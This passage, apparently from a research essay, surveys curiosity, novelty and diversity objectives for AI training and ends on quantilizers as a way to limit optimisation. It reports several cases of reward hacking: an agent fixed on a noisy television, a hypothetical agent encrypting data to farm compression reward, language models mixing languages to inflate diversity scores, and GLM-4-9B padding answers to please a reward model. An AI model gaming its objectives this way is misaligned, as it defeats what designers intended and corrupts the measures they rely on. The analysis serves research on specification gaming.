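A designer can instead group similar images and count visits to each group. Grouping is hard to avoid in large environments, because counting is not feasible when there are too many unique states (*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, 2021). "Pseudo-counts" replace the tally with a statistical model that estimates how familiar a state is. According to Herrmann and Schmidhuber's *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), the result then depends entirely on how that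 model groups or smooths the states. The designer still has to decide which differences matter, even though the formula was mainly supposed to settle that question.

An agent that spreads its visits as widely as possible will eventually visit every reachable state equally often. If it controls a grid of 100 squares, each black or white, it can make about 10³⁰ pictures, nearly all of them random speckle. An agent that gave every picture equal time would hardly ever produce one that a person could recognise.

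### Prediction error and the noisy television

Another approach gives the agent a model that predicts what it will observe next, and rewards it when the prediction is wrong. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used

*r* = ‖*f*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − φ(*x*ₜ₊₁)‖²,

where *x*ₜ is the agent's observation at time *t* and *a*ₜ is its action. The function φ turns an observation into a list of numbers, *f* predicts that list for the next observation, and the reward is the squared distance between prediction and result.

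They trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving them the game score or telling them when a game ended. With one choice of φ, the agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, a longer run of hits leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks. Running out of lives brings back the original wall, which the agent can already predict, so it learned to stay alive.

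Burda and colleagues suggest that these results may be partly due to how the games were designed, since good designers lead players from one new challenge to the next. Prediction error was a good proxy in games that people had already made interesting. It sometimes failed even in those, and in a few games the curious agents did worse than random play.

Rewarding an agent for prediction error fails badly when the agent can find a source of randomness. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin, scores heads as 1 and tails as 0, and earns the squared error of its prediction. Its best prediction is always 0.5, so it earns 0.25 on every toss, however long it watches. It earns nothing in a corridor it has learned to predict. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*, after the usual illustration of a television showing random images, which would hold such an agent's attention for ever.

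One defence is to choose φ so that it represents only what the agent's actions affect, which filters out a television that changes by itself. Burda and colleagues got around this defence by putting a television in a three-dimensional maze and letting the agent change the channel, so that the randomness came from the agent's own actions. The television greatly slowed the agents in learning to reach the goal, although some learned to reach it reliably after long enough. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking, since it maximises the reward without teaching the agent anything useful.

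In a later method, random network distillation, the agent predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network from the current observation. The network always gives the same output for the same image, so the agent's prediction error shrinks as the image becomes familiar. According to *BAMDP Shaping*, this agent would eventually stop watching a television that switched at random between a few images, but could watch for ever if the images were always new.

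*BAMDP Shaping* also describes another fix, which rewards changes in the prediction error. The agent then gains reward when it turns towards the television and loses reward when it turns away. If *E*ₜ is the error at time *t* and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards, the agent receives γ*E*ₜ₊₁ − *E*ₜ at each step. As long as the error stays bounded, the discounted rewards over an endless run add up to −*E*₀. This total depends only on the starting error, so no behaviour can raise it. The signal therefore cannot be gamed, but it also cannot serve as a goal, because in the long run it gives the agent no reason to prefer a varied life to a dull one. It can still help an agent learn some other task sooner.

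### Rewarding improvement

Noise is a problem because the agent's predictions of it never improve. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had proposed a prediction-error reward the year before, suggested rewarding the reduction in error rather than the error itself. This *learning progress* is the error before learning minus the error afterwards. For the coin it soon becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and an agent sitting in the dark also earns nothing once it expects darkness.

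Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, developed this into a general theory of curiosity. The agent stores everything it has observed and tries to describe the record in as few bits as possible. If *C*(*p*, *h*) is the number of bits that compression program *p* needs for history *h*, the reward for *compression progress* is

*r*ₜ₊₁ = *C*(*p*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁) − *C*(*p*ₜ₊₁, *h*ₜ₊₁).

Both terms use the same history, so the agent earns nothing just for receiving data that are easy to describe. It has to find a regularity it had missed. Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that greatly shortens the description of many falling objects, so discovering it would bring a large reward.

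The theory fits several things people say about boredom. A song heard ten times in a row offers nothing more to learn, and a song in a completely unfamiliar style may sound like noise. The best choice is a new song with a pattern the listener can pick up quickly. The reward depends on what the listener already knows, so the theory also explains why people trained in twelve-tone music tend to enjoy Schönberg more than others do. Schmidhuber extends the account to jokes, painting and his own delight in learning to juggle.

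Adding up the rewards over a lifetime makes it easier to see what the formula favours. Each one equals the length of the old description, plus the cost of describing the newest observation with the old program, minus the length of the new description. When the rewards are summed, the intermediate descriptions cancel. Apart from a constant for the starting program, this leaves

total reward = bits needed for each observation as it arrived − bits needed for the whole history at the end.

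The ideal life by this measure consists of data that look completely random when they arrive and later turn out to be trivially simple. Scientific discovery is somewhat like this, but there are much easier ways to produce such data.

### Encrypting data and revealing the key

Schmidhuber presented the theory at the Singularity Summit in 2009. According to *unforeseen maximum*, an Alignment Forum article, he proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI, and expected it to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would instead build devices that generate random secret keys, use them to encrypt very regular streams of 1s and 0s, and then reveal the keys.

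Suppose a device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the stream looks random and takes about a million bits to describe. Once the agent has the key and a general decryption program, the description needs little more than 256 bits. This shortens the description by over 999,000 bits, nearly the maximum possible for a million-bit stream, and the device can repeat the process with another key. Physics provides such gains far less often, since more than two centuries separated Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's.

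The article gives this as its example of an *unforeseen maximum*, an option the designer never considered that scores higher than everything they had in mind. It suggests people overlook such options because they naturally search for plans that seem attractive and normal to them.

The encryption trick is hard to rule out without also ruling out things the theory was meant to explain. A compressor with unlimited computing power would try every key and decrypt the data immediately, so it would make no progress when the key appeared. But it would also find every other regularity at once, so it would get no reward from science either. Compression progress exists only for a learner with limited computing power, and encryption exploits that limit. Schmidhuber also offers a measure that penalises running time as well as program length, but decryption is fast, so the penalty would be small.

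Refusing to count data that the agent had generated for itself would exclude experiments and works of art, which Schmidhuber describes as ways of creating data with new regularities. Forbidding encryption would leave close substitutes. Schmidhuber notes that the digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, although a very short program produces all of them. A device could therefore show long runs of such digits and then reveal the program. *Unforeseen maximum* warns that blocking one bad option often leads an optimiser to the most similar one that remains.

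Schmidhuber's paper predates the exchange and makes a more modest claim than the one Yudkowsky attacked. Schmidhuber gives the agent separate rewards for outside goals and for curiosity, and argues that curiosity is useful to an agent with limited computing power and rare outside rewards. He explicitly sets aside whether curiosity might "kill the cat". On this view, the encryption device is a malfunction of a tool, like the noisy television, and designers can try to repair it. This argument supports using compression progress to aid exploration, but not making it an AI's ultimate goal.

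### Predicting where progress will come

Learning progress also has a more practical weakness. An agent can measure it only after learning, but needs a forecast to decide what to study next. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect in the future, and ask whether past progress predicts it.

In their model, a learner tries increasingly complex explanations of some data, and has a breakthrough when one of them shortens the total description. If the last breakthrough came at a complexity of *m* bits and the learner has now reached *t* bits, the chance of another is roughly 2^−(*t* − *m*), multiplied by a factor that depends on the length of the data. Each additional bit without a breakthrough halves the chance, so ten more bits cut it about a thousandfold. The chance depends far more on how recently the last breakthrough came than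 on how many there have been or how large they were, although existing methods often rely on the size of the latest improvement.

How much further progress a learner should expect also depends on how its data are produced. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare data typed at random with the output of programs typed at random, which is more likely to have hidden structure. If the current description is 101 bits longer than the complexity the learner has reached, a further breakthrough is about 100 times as likely for data from random programs as for randomly typed data, and the expected progress is about 2,500 times as great. If the data are instead assumed to come from programs that are both short and fast, further progress is very unlikely.

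The proofs involve running times that no physical computer could reach. To see whether the pattern holds in practice, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in one. Recent progress again predicted more progress, and the expected gains shrank as the time since the last progress grew.

This is good evidence that a learner can forecast compression progress to some extent, but it does not make the progress more worthwhile. A device that keeps encrypting streams and revealing the keys would look like an excellent subject for study, because the learner's last breakthrough would always be recent.

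### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed *novelty search* for evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly select and alter the best candidates in a population. They replaced the usual measure of success with a measure of how differently a candidate behaves:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ *d*(*b*(*x*), *b*ᵢ).

Here *b*(*x*) is a description of candidate *x*'s behaviour, and the sum adds up the distances *d* from *b*(*x*) to the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of past ones. A candidate scores highly if no similar behaviour has appeared before.

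*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compared two ways of selecting simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. Selecting the robots that finished nearest the goal filled the population with robots stuck in those dead ends, and solved the harder maze in only 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search, which ignored the goal when choosing which robots to keep, solved it in 39 of 40. Pursuing an objective directly can therefore be a poor way of reaching it, because the necessary intermediate steps may score badly.

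The result depended on Lehman and Stanley's choice to describe a robot's behaviour by its final position. In a closed maze, a robot can finish somewhere new only by getting through more of the corridors, so novelty and skill increase together. When they opened the maze's outer wall, robots could reach any number of new positions by wandering outside, and novelty search lost most of its advantage. At the extreme, novelty search in an open world would scatter robots ever more widely over empty ground. If the description had instead recorded every turn of the wheels, robots could have scored highly by twitching in new ways without leaving the start.

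Lehman and Stanley later proposed a measure of *impressiveness* which, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe it, treats a hard-to-reach result as proof of the work behind it. This measure would exclude the twitching robots, but it would not exclude opening a combination lock by trying a billion codes.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

Every formula so far requires somebody to decide which differences count. Jenny Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a language model could decide. Their system, OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), relies on people having written a great deal about what they find interesting or dull. It prompts a language model with the tasks an agent can already do, and the model picks which of the remaining tasks would be worthwhile and new. The agent then practises the chosen tasks on which it is also making progress.

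An agent guided only by learning progress can waste time on minor variations, such as collecting a slightly different number of the same object, because it can improve at each one. In the experiments, agents trained with OMNI learned more than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. A 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, removed the fixed list of tasks. Its language models write code for new simulated environments and compare each proposal with similar tasks in an archive to judge whether it is interestingly different.

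Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this approach works in practice but question how far it will generalise. A machine may not learn most from what a person would like to learn next, and a language model has no special information about which discoveries it is close to making. In fields people have not yet explored, it might not be able to tell a promising direction from a dead end. MAGELLAN, a 2025 system from Loris Gaven and colleagues, addresses part of this problem by training a language-model agent to predict its own learning progress.

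How serious these objections are depends on the purpose. A human idea of what is interesting may hold back a machine meant to improve without human help. But it is the right target if the goal is a future that people would find interesting, and the machine's learning progress is then the doubtful proxy. In that case, the language model's judgement may still diverge from people's when a system optimises hard against it.

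OMNI's results do not test that, but they do show that a language model is a better guide than chance among the tasks it considered. Similarly, mild optimisation against a reward model improved summaries before heavier optimisation ruined them. Language models also favour a narrow range of ideas, as their many metaphors comparing time to a river suggest. Until people have tried and enjoyed the activities that a model rates highest after a long search, it is safer to assume that OMNI moves the gap between objective and true value into a learned proxy. That gap is probably much smaller than the one a visit count leaves, but harder to inspect.

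### What people tire of

People get sick of a song and enjoy it again a year later. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* made this point about strawberries, which may be nearly as good every six months as they were the first time. Schmidhuber's agent stores everything, so a song it has fully compressed can never become interesting again. A designer could add forgetting to the formula, but an agent that controlled its own memory could then erase and remake the same discovery endlessly.

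Boredom also depends on what an activity is for. Another commenter observed that people do not tire of breathing, or of pressing the jump button in a video game, because they do these things as a means to something else. A third described boredom as a complaint that the current activity has not recently served any of one's goals. If that is right, the same movement can be tedious or absorbing depending on its purpose, and its frequency and predictability are not enough to tell which.

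The same life can also be varied at one level of description and repetitive at another. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game as new until it can watch its own code and sees that it evaluates positions and sorts moves the same way each time. He also imagines aliens who get bored so easily that they never play a game long enough to become good at it. Their civilisation would seem needlessly chaotic to people. A formula whose score always rises with novelty would rank the aliens' way of life above one that left time for mastery.

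Understanding a pattern does not always end people's interest in it. A reporter covering Schmidhuber's talk for The New Atlantis (2009) objected that even if fractals lie behind a Jackson Pollock painting, people admire the painting and not the equations. A musician may spend decades on a Bach partita she could write out from memory.

Measuring how bored people feel would not be enough either. *Against Against Boredom* describes a simple agent whose pleasure equals the rate at which its prospects are improving, plus a constant. When nothing is improving, only the constant remains. In people the constant seems to be negative, and they experience it as boredom. Raising it would turn stagnation into bliss without changing the agent's prospects.

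Schmidhuber's theory of beauty and interest deliberately leaves out some of the reasons people value familiar things. If someone finds a song beautiful because it recalls a first kiss, he classes that pleasure as an external reward, outside the theory. A couple might play such a song every anniversary and find that it means more to them each time, but visit counts, prediction error and compression progress would all give the fortieth playing a lower score than the first.

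## Can diversity be measured and rewarded without being gamed?

A *diversity measure* scores how different the members of a set are from one another, so a single item has no diversity. OpenAI's wedding stories, for example, were repetitive only as a collection. Novelty signals compare each new item with a growing record of past items, whereas a diversity measure compares only the items in the set. A playlist for a couple's fortieth anniversary can therefore be as varied as the one for their first, even though they know every song.

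A diversity score for a whole set of answers is hard to turn into a reward for each answer. Suppose a set contains two copies of one joke and one different joke. Removing either copy loses no variety, so neither copy seems to contribute anything, yet removing both would lose the joke. A training method needs a rule for dividing the credit. It also needs a way to stop the model from producing varied but poor answers.

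### Counting kinds

Ecologists have long measured the diversity of a habitat by sorting its animals or plants into species. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the population in category *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

and e^*H* is the *effective number* of categories. Ten stories split evenly between romance and horror have an effective number of 2. Nine romances and one horror story have an effective number of only 1.38.

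This formula treats all categories as equally different, so ten books about ten breeds of dog score the same as ten books about ten unrelated subjects. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses Andy Stirling's 2007 framework, which separates *variety* (how many categories there are), *balance* (how evenly items fall into them) and *disparity* (how different the categories are). Entropy over categories leaves out disparity.

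Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, replace the categories with a *similarity function*, which gives every pair of items a number, usually from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. For *n* items, these numbers form a table *K* with *n* rows and *n* columns. Dividing the table by *n* and computing its *eigenvalues* gives *n* numbers that are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can play the part of the category shares. The score is

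Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*.

With two items of similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Identical items give eigenvalues of 1 and 0 and a score of 1. Items with nothing in common give two eigenvalues of 0.5 and a score of 2. A similarity of 0.5 gives eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of about 1.75. In general, *n* identical items score 1 and *n* completely different items score *n*. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give to rare items.

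### Scoring the same sentences twice

Four sentences can express one idea in different words, as in "Time is a river", "Hours flow downstream", "Our days drift past like water" and "The years run to the sea", or four ideas in nearly the same words, as in "Time is a river", "Time is a thief", "Time is a healer" and "Time is a teacher".

One similarity function could be the share of words that two sentences have in common. The paraphrases share no words, so every pair has a similarity of 0, while any two sentences in the set of different ideas share three words out of four, a similarity of 0.75. A reader who compares meanings could supply another function, giving each pair of paraphrases 0.9 and each pair of different ideas 0.1.

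| Set of four sentences | Vendi score by wording | Vendi score by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One idea, four wordings | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Four ideas, one wording | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The two functions rank the sets in opposite orders, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either. A poet looking for the best way to phrase one image would want the first set, while someone still looking for an image would want the second. Choosing the similarity function is therefore a value judgement, and the rest of the calculation only applies it. Friedman and Dieng found that the choice also affected results for pictures. The main differences were in lightness and colour when they compared pixels, but some were between breeds of cat when they used a network trained to recognise objects.

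People who agree on a similarity function can still get different answers from different diversity formulas. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items in which only variety, balance or disparity changed, checking whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. The most popular measure, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several alternatives, and its agreement with the correct ranking was about half as high on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data. No measure was reliable on all three components with real text, and none could detect differences in meaning when the embeddings represented style.

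The choice of diversity formula can reverse a practical conclusion. In a comparison of programs that generate molecules, one program ranked among the most diverse by average distance but last by the Vendi score. Most pairs of its molecules were dissimilar, but it had also produced clusters of exact or near duplicates.

### The most diverse set

Each of these measures has a highest-scoring set, and it is rarely one that anybody would want:

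- **Entropy over categories** is highest when every category gets an equal share. A maximally diverse list of headache remedies would give useless ones as much room as those that work.
- **Lexical diversity**, such as the share of word sequences that appear only once, is close to its maximum for strings of random words.
- **Average distance** favours opposite extremes. If opinions lie on a line from 0 to 1, spreading them evenly gives an average distance of about 0.33, but putting half at each end gives 0.5. A system collecting views on a tax rate would return only 0 and 100 per cent.
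- **Embedding measures**, including the Vendi score when it uses embeddings, can rise when answers change language or format without containing a new idea.

Friedman and Dieng acknowledge that random noise can get a high Vendi score and recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality. An optimiser can then exploit errors in either measure.

### Filling a grid

*Quality-diversity search* combines quality and diversity by looking for the best item of each kind. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced the best-known version, MAP-Elites, in 2015. A designer chooses a few features and divides the possible combinations of their values into cells. For short stories, the features might be tone (comic, neutral or tragic) and ending (happy, open or sad), which makes nine cells. The program repeatedly takes a stored story, alters it and works out which cell the new story belongs in.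 It keeps the new story if that cell is empty or holds a worse one.

Researchers usually score the whole grid by adding up the quality of the stored items. A second comic story with a happy ending adds nothing unless it is better than the first, so copying the best story nine times doesn't help. Any decent story also replaces random text of the same kind, but random text can stay in a cell if the search never finds anything better to put there. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to store thousands of ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged the robot, it usually needed no more than two minutes to find one that still worked.

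Tone is harder to compute than the movement of a leg, so Herbie Bradley and colleagues had language models write the variations and judge their quality and features, in a 2023 method called Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback. On creative-writing tasks, the method filled more of the grid with good texts than methods without a grid did, and the researchers reported reasonable agreement between AI and human ratings.

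A grid makes the value judgement easy to inspect, because somebody has to name the features and, as Friedman and Dieng point out, choose the size of the cells. But the grid doesn't reward variation in anything else, so all nine stories could be about a lighthouse keeper and still fill it.

### Preferring the unusual answer

Methods for training language models usually reward variety without a grid. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which pairs of answers DPO learns from. Ordinary DPO contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The paper's method, DivPO, contrasts the most unusual answer among those scoring near the top with the most ordinary among those scoring near the bottom. A setting determines how far below the best score an answer can fall and still count as near the top.

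They first asked models for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation, 10,000 times. GPT-4o produced about 255 different names, 74 cities and 38 occupations. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ordinary DPO produced about 1,160 names, 320 cities and 1,080 occupations. After training with DivPO, the Llama model produced about 5,200 names, 4,500 cities and 6,500 occupations, and its score from a reward model did not fall. However, the training reward checked only the format of each answer, so an invented city or an absurd occupation would have counted as a success.

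In a second test, the models listed five words for a story with a given title. One version of DivPO produced 74.6 per cent more variety than DPO, measured by the number of different words, and scored 6.4 per cent lower on the reward model. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of them. The DivPO lists contained 58 different words and had the same average quality score, though "ennui" and "sunlit" have little obvious connection to the title.

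Lanchantin and colleagues tried three definitions of "unusual". Compared with the untrained model, the number of different words rose by 35 per cent when they chose answers to which the model gave a low probability, by 16 per cent when they chose answers with rare words, and by 2 per cent when they asked another language model to pick the most diverse answer. The test counted words, so it favoured definitions that reward rare ones. The language-model judge may have been choosing answers for differences that a word count misses. All the quality scores came from a reward model, so we can't tell from the results whether people would have accepted the trade between quality and diversity.

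### Multiplying quality by difference

DARLING, a method from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, rewards differences in meaning. The model writes several answers to a request, and a classifier decides which of them are equivalent. Each answer then earns

quality × share of the other answers that differ from it.

Suppose two of four jokes about programming rely on the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so the method multiplies its quality by two-thirds, while the remaining jokes keep their full score. A bug joke with a quality of 0.9 scores 0.6, less than one of the other jokes with a quality of 0.7. An answer with a quality of zero therefore scores zero, however original it is.

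The researchers trained Llama models on 10,000 requests from real conversations and used *NoveltyBench* to test how varied the models' answers were. GPT-4o judged how often the models' answers beat a standard set. A separate experiment used competition mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives results for the smaller Llama model and the Qwen model.

| Reward used in training | Win rate in chat | Distinct answers out of 10 | Maths problems solved at first attempt |
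|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.9% | 5.28 | 14.3% |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 | 23.4% |
| Quality × share of unique four-word sequences | 53.8% | 3.59 | 22.5% |
| Quality × difference in meaning (DARLING) | 55.2% | 5.49 | 26.9% |

The diversity measure in the third row was easy to game. On the mathematics problems, the model often raised its share of unique word sequences by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. Neither helped it find the answer, and it solved slightly fewer problems than a model trained on quality alone.

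DARLING restored the lost variety and raised the win rate, but part of the gain in quality came from another change. Li and colleagues also stopped rescaling the rewards within each group of answers, which alone raised the quality-only model's win rate to 52.6 per cent. That is the fairer baseline for DARLING's 55.2 per cent. The same change raised the quality-only model's variety only to 2.28 distinct answers, so the evidence that DARLING increases variety is much stronger. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING won 31.1 per cent of comparisons and the quality-only model 33.9 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

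This diversity measure partly reflects human judgement, because the chat classifier was trained on pairs of answers that annotators had labelled as equivalent or different. But the classifier that *NoveltyBench* uses to count distinct answers was trained on the same labels. If both classifiers make the same mistake, a model that exploits that mistake during training will also appear more varied on *NoveltyBench*.

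How diverse a set of answers is depends on what counts as a difference, as one of the published examples shows. A user asked for a single website to try first for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The larger Llama model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a paragraph of reasons. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. A shopper who just wanted a website would count three suggestions and might be annoyed by the paragraphs.

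### Numbered roles and a quality gate

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called MoDA, which lets the user choose whether to have variety. During training, the model answers each request six times under instructions such as "You are role 1" and "You are role 2", which don't describe the roles. Each answer earns a reward for quality. Answers that pass a quality threshold, which depends on how well the original model answered the same request, also earn a reward based on their distance from the most similar of the other five answers. Using the nearest answer instead of the average prevents the split into two extreme camps, because each answer in a camp would closely resemble another and earn almost nothing for diversity.

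When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 18 different shades before training and 40 afterwards. Its Vendi score on open-ended requests not used in training rose from 1.83 to 4.40. Its average on seven tests of general ability also rose from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent. The model took those tests by giving ordinary single answers without a role, so the results show that training did no general damage, but they don't show that the varied answers were good.

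The loss of quality was clearer when the model reasoned before answering. Its Vendi score on *NoveltyBench* rose from 2.67 to 7.63, but answer quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On a task that asked for plausible future research papers, with reasoning switched off, quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96 and variety hardly changed.

Without the threshold, training only for diversity produced the most varied answers, but the model's accuracy collapsed when it answered under the numbered roles. Adding quality and diversity together without a threshold worked only if the researchers chose the weights carefully. Even with the threshold, they had to penalise answers in the wrong language, because models otherwise raised their diversity scores by mixing languages. Another model, GLM-4-9B, gamed the quality measure instead. The reward model tended to score long answers higher, and GLM-4-9B padded its answers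 with openings such as "As a model...". Removing these openings raised its quality score on *NoveltyBench* from about 2.7 to 3.3, still well below the 4.14 it had scored before training.

The paper also prints six answers to a request for a well-received book that often appears in lists of the best books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. The trained model named six different books, but four of them had "night" in the title: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. *The Night Fire*, a crime thriller, is also an odd choice for a list of the best books.

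### Letting a program decide what counts as different

For some problems, a program can check both whether a solution is correct and which solution it is. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark of such problems. RLVR is reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. One task, which may have several correct answers, is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. Rewording a solution doesn't change the checker's result, so the tricks that worked on word counts don't work here.

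Their measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions:

1 − Σ *q*ᵢ²,

where *q*ᵢ is the share of correct answers that use solution *i*. Two equally common solutions score 0.5, and a 90/10 split scores 0.18. Wrong answers don't count, so a model can't raise its score by making varied mistakes. The measure also separates variety from accuracy. On one set of colouring problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was correct every time, but 95 per cent of pairs of its answers to the same problem were identical.

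The training method Re:Max stores one example of each correct solution that the model finds during training and regularly trains the model on all the stored solutions for a problem, with equal weight. A solution found once therefore counts as much in this training as one found a thousand times, which counteracts the tendency of a common answer to crowd out an equally good rare one. Because Re:Max adds no bonus for being different, it gives the model no incentive to invent strange answers.

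In tests on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, Re:Max had nearly twice the effective number of correct solutions that a standard method had, and its chance of solving a problem in eight attempts was 90 per cent higher. The researchers also took eight answers from each model and then removed an option from the task, such as an ingredient or a colour. The models trained with replay were more likely to have already given an answer that still worked.

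These results are the best evidence that variety doesn't have to reduce quality, but they come from small models on tasks with exact checkers. Re:Max can also preserve only solutions the model has already found. On two of the five kinds of task, a strong KL penalty preserved variety better, because the original model could already produce many solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues add that the number of solutions doesn't show how good they are, and that a different solution may be risky or costly even if it passes the checker.

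The researchers had to define what made two solutions different, because the checker could not determine this, and they sensibly used different criteria for different tasks. In the algebra problems, two routes to the same answer count as two solutions, while in the colouring problems only the final colouring matters.

### Which differences matter

Designers can specify variety along dimensions they can name and measure, such as a story's ending or the colours in a network. An optimiser can satisfy such a specification completely and still repeat itself in every other respect, as the stories about the lighthouse keeper do. A list of dimensions can be incomplete, just as a list of values can. Designers can add the main character's occupation to the grid, but only after someone notices that the lighthouse keeper keeps recurring.

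People could instead judge the sets directly. Su and colleagues point out that such judgements are expensive, practical only for small sets and easily swayed by other things, such as how well the texts are written. Most results for DivPO, DARLING and MoDA therefore rely on reward models, language-model judges and embeddings, so it is uncertain how much of the extra variety a reader would notice or want.

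The human labels behind DARLING's classifier follow the *NoveltyBench* rule, under which a second answer counts as different only if it would benefit someone who had seen the first. That depends on who is asking and why. A second Bellroy recommendation might help someone deciding whether to trust the brand, but not someone who wants another shop. No similarity function can settle this from the two answers alone, because it would also need information about the person.

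## What helps when the objective remains incomplete?

Designers may never finish listing everything they value or every difference that matters to them, but they can still change how a system uses an objective they know is incomplete. They can limit how hard it optimises, keep it close to behaviour they have already seen, revise the objective as problems appear, or have the system treat the objective as evidence of what they want. Each method reduces the system's capability somewhat and relies on information the designers may not have.

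### Optimising less

A maximiser takes the highest-scoring action it can find, however strange. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a *base distribution*, a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take in the same position. It ranks those actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 0.01, it picks from the best 1 per cent.

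The quantilizer discards the other 99 per cent and scales up what remains, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. Its expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of the base distribution, or 1/*q* times in general. This limit holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to specify. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's results, quantilizing is also the best strategy that keeps harm within this limit.

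Cross and colleagues present their theorems as a reason to limit optimisation in this way. If a disastrous spike in the objective covers a millionth of the base distribution, a strong enough maximiser always ends up on it, while a 0.01-quantilizer does so with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer also avoids repeating a single top-scoring output. With a base distribution of a million equally likely stories, it would draw from the best 10,000.

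The bound is useful against a disaster only if that disaster is rare enough in the base distribution. If people cause it in one case in 50, a limit of 100 times that rate is above 100% and so rules nothing out.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) identifies another weakness. Suppose designers know only that the unscored effects of 100 equally common actions average zero. If unscored effects can only be harmful, each must be zero. But if 99 of the actions each bring an unscored benefit of 100, the last can do 9,900 of harm without changing the average. A 0.01-quantilizer would choose that action every time if it had the highest score. Taylor's bound still holds for harm counted separately from benefit, but these designers never measured harm separately.

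Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, and the agent trained to maximise that reward fell over. The quantilizers learned from only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they beat the maximising agents on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including the only one to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

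A language model trained on human writing could supply the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking such a model how a good person would carry out a task, sampling many answers and keeping the best. This is best-of-*n* sampling, which has a similar bound. A harmful answer can be chosen only if it is among the *n* answers drawn, so it is at most *n* times as likely to be chosen as it is to appear in a single sample. Studies of best-of-*n* are therefore the closest thing to tests of quantilizers on language models.

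The essay casts doubt on whether quantilizing is worth using, because whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous. If only one human plan in a billion would solve a problem, *q* has to be about one in a billion, and the bound then allows a billion times the base level of harm. Finding such a plan by sampling would also take about a billion attempts. A commenter replies that a quantilizer should be compared with a maximiser, not with the language model alone. That is a reasonable defence for tasks that a capable person could do on a good day, but a weak one for tasks far beyond human ability.

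Repeated use weakens the guarantee much faster. Suppose a trading program makes ten decisions in a row, and at each one a person would buy a particular share one time in ten. Ten purchases would crash the market, but a person would make all ten only once in ten billion sequences. If buying always scores highest, a program that quantilizes each decision separately with *q* at 0.1 buys every time. For the whole sequence, the guarantee limits expected harm only to ten billion times the person's, which gives no protection against the crash.

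The program could instead quantilize complete ten-step plans. This would restore the original bound, but the program could react to events only if its plans included responses to them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to sequences of decisions by treating the unknown harm as a penalty within the reward, and gives an efficient method for computing the result. It generalises an earlier approach that assumed the harms from separate rounds were independent. The crash violates that assumption because no single purchase causes it, so the program's description of each situation would need to include its earlier purchases.

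### Staying close to known behaviour

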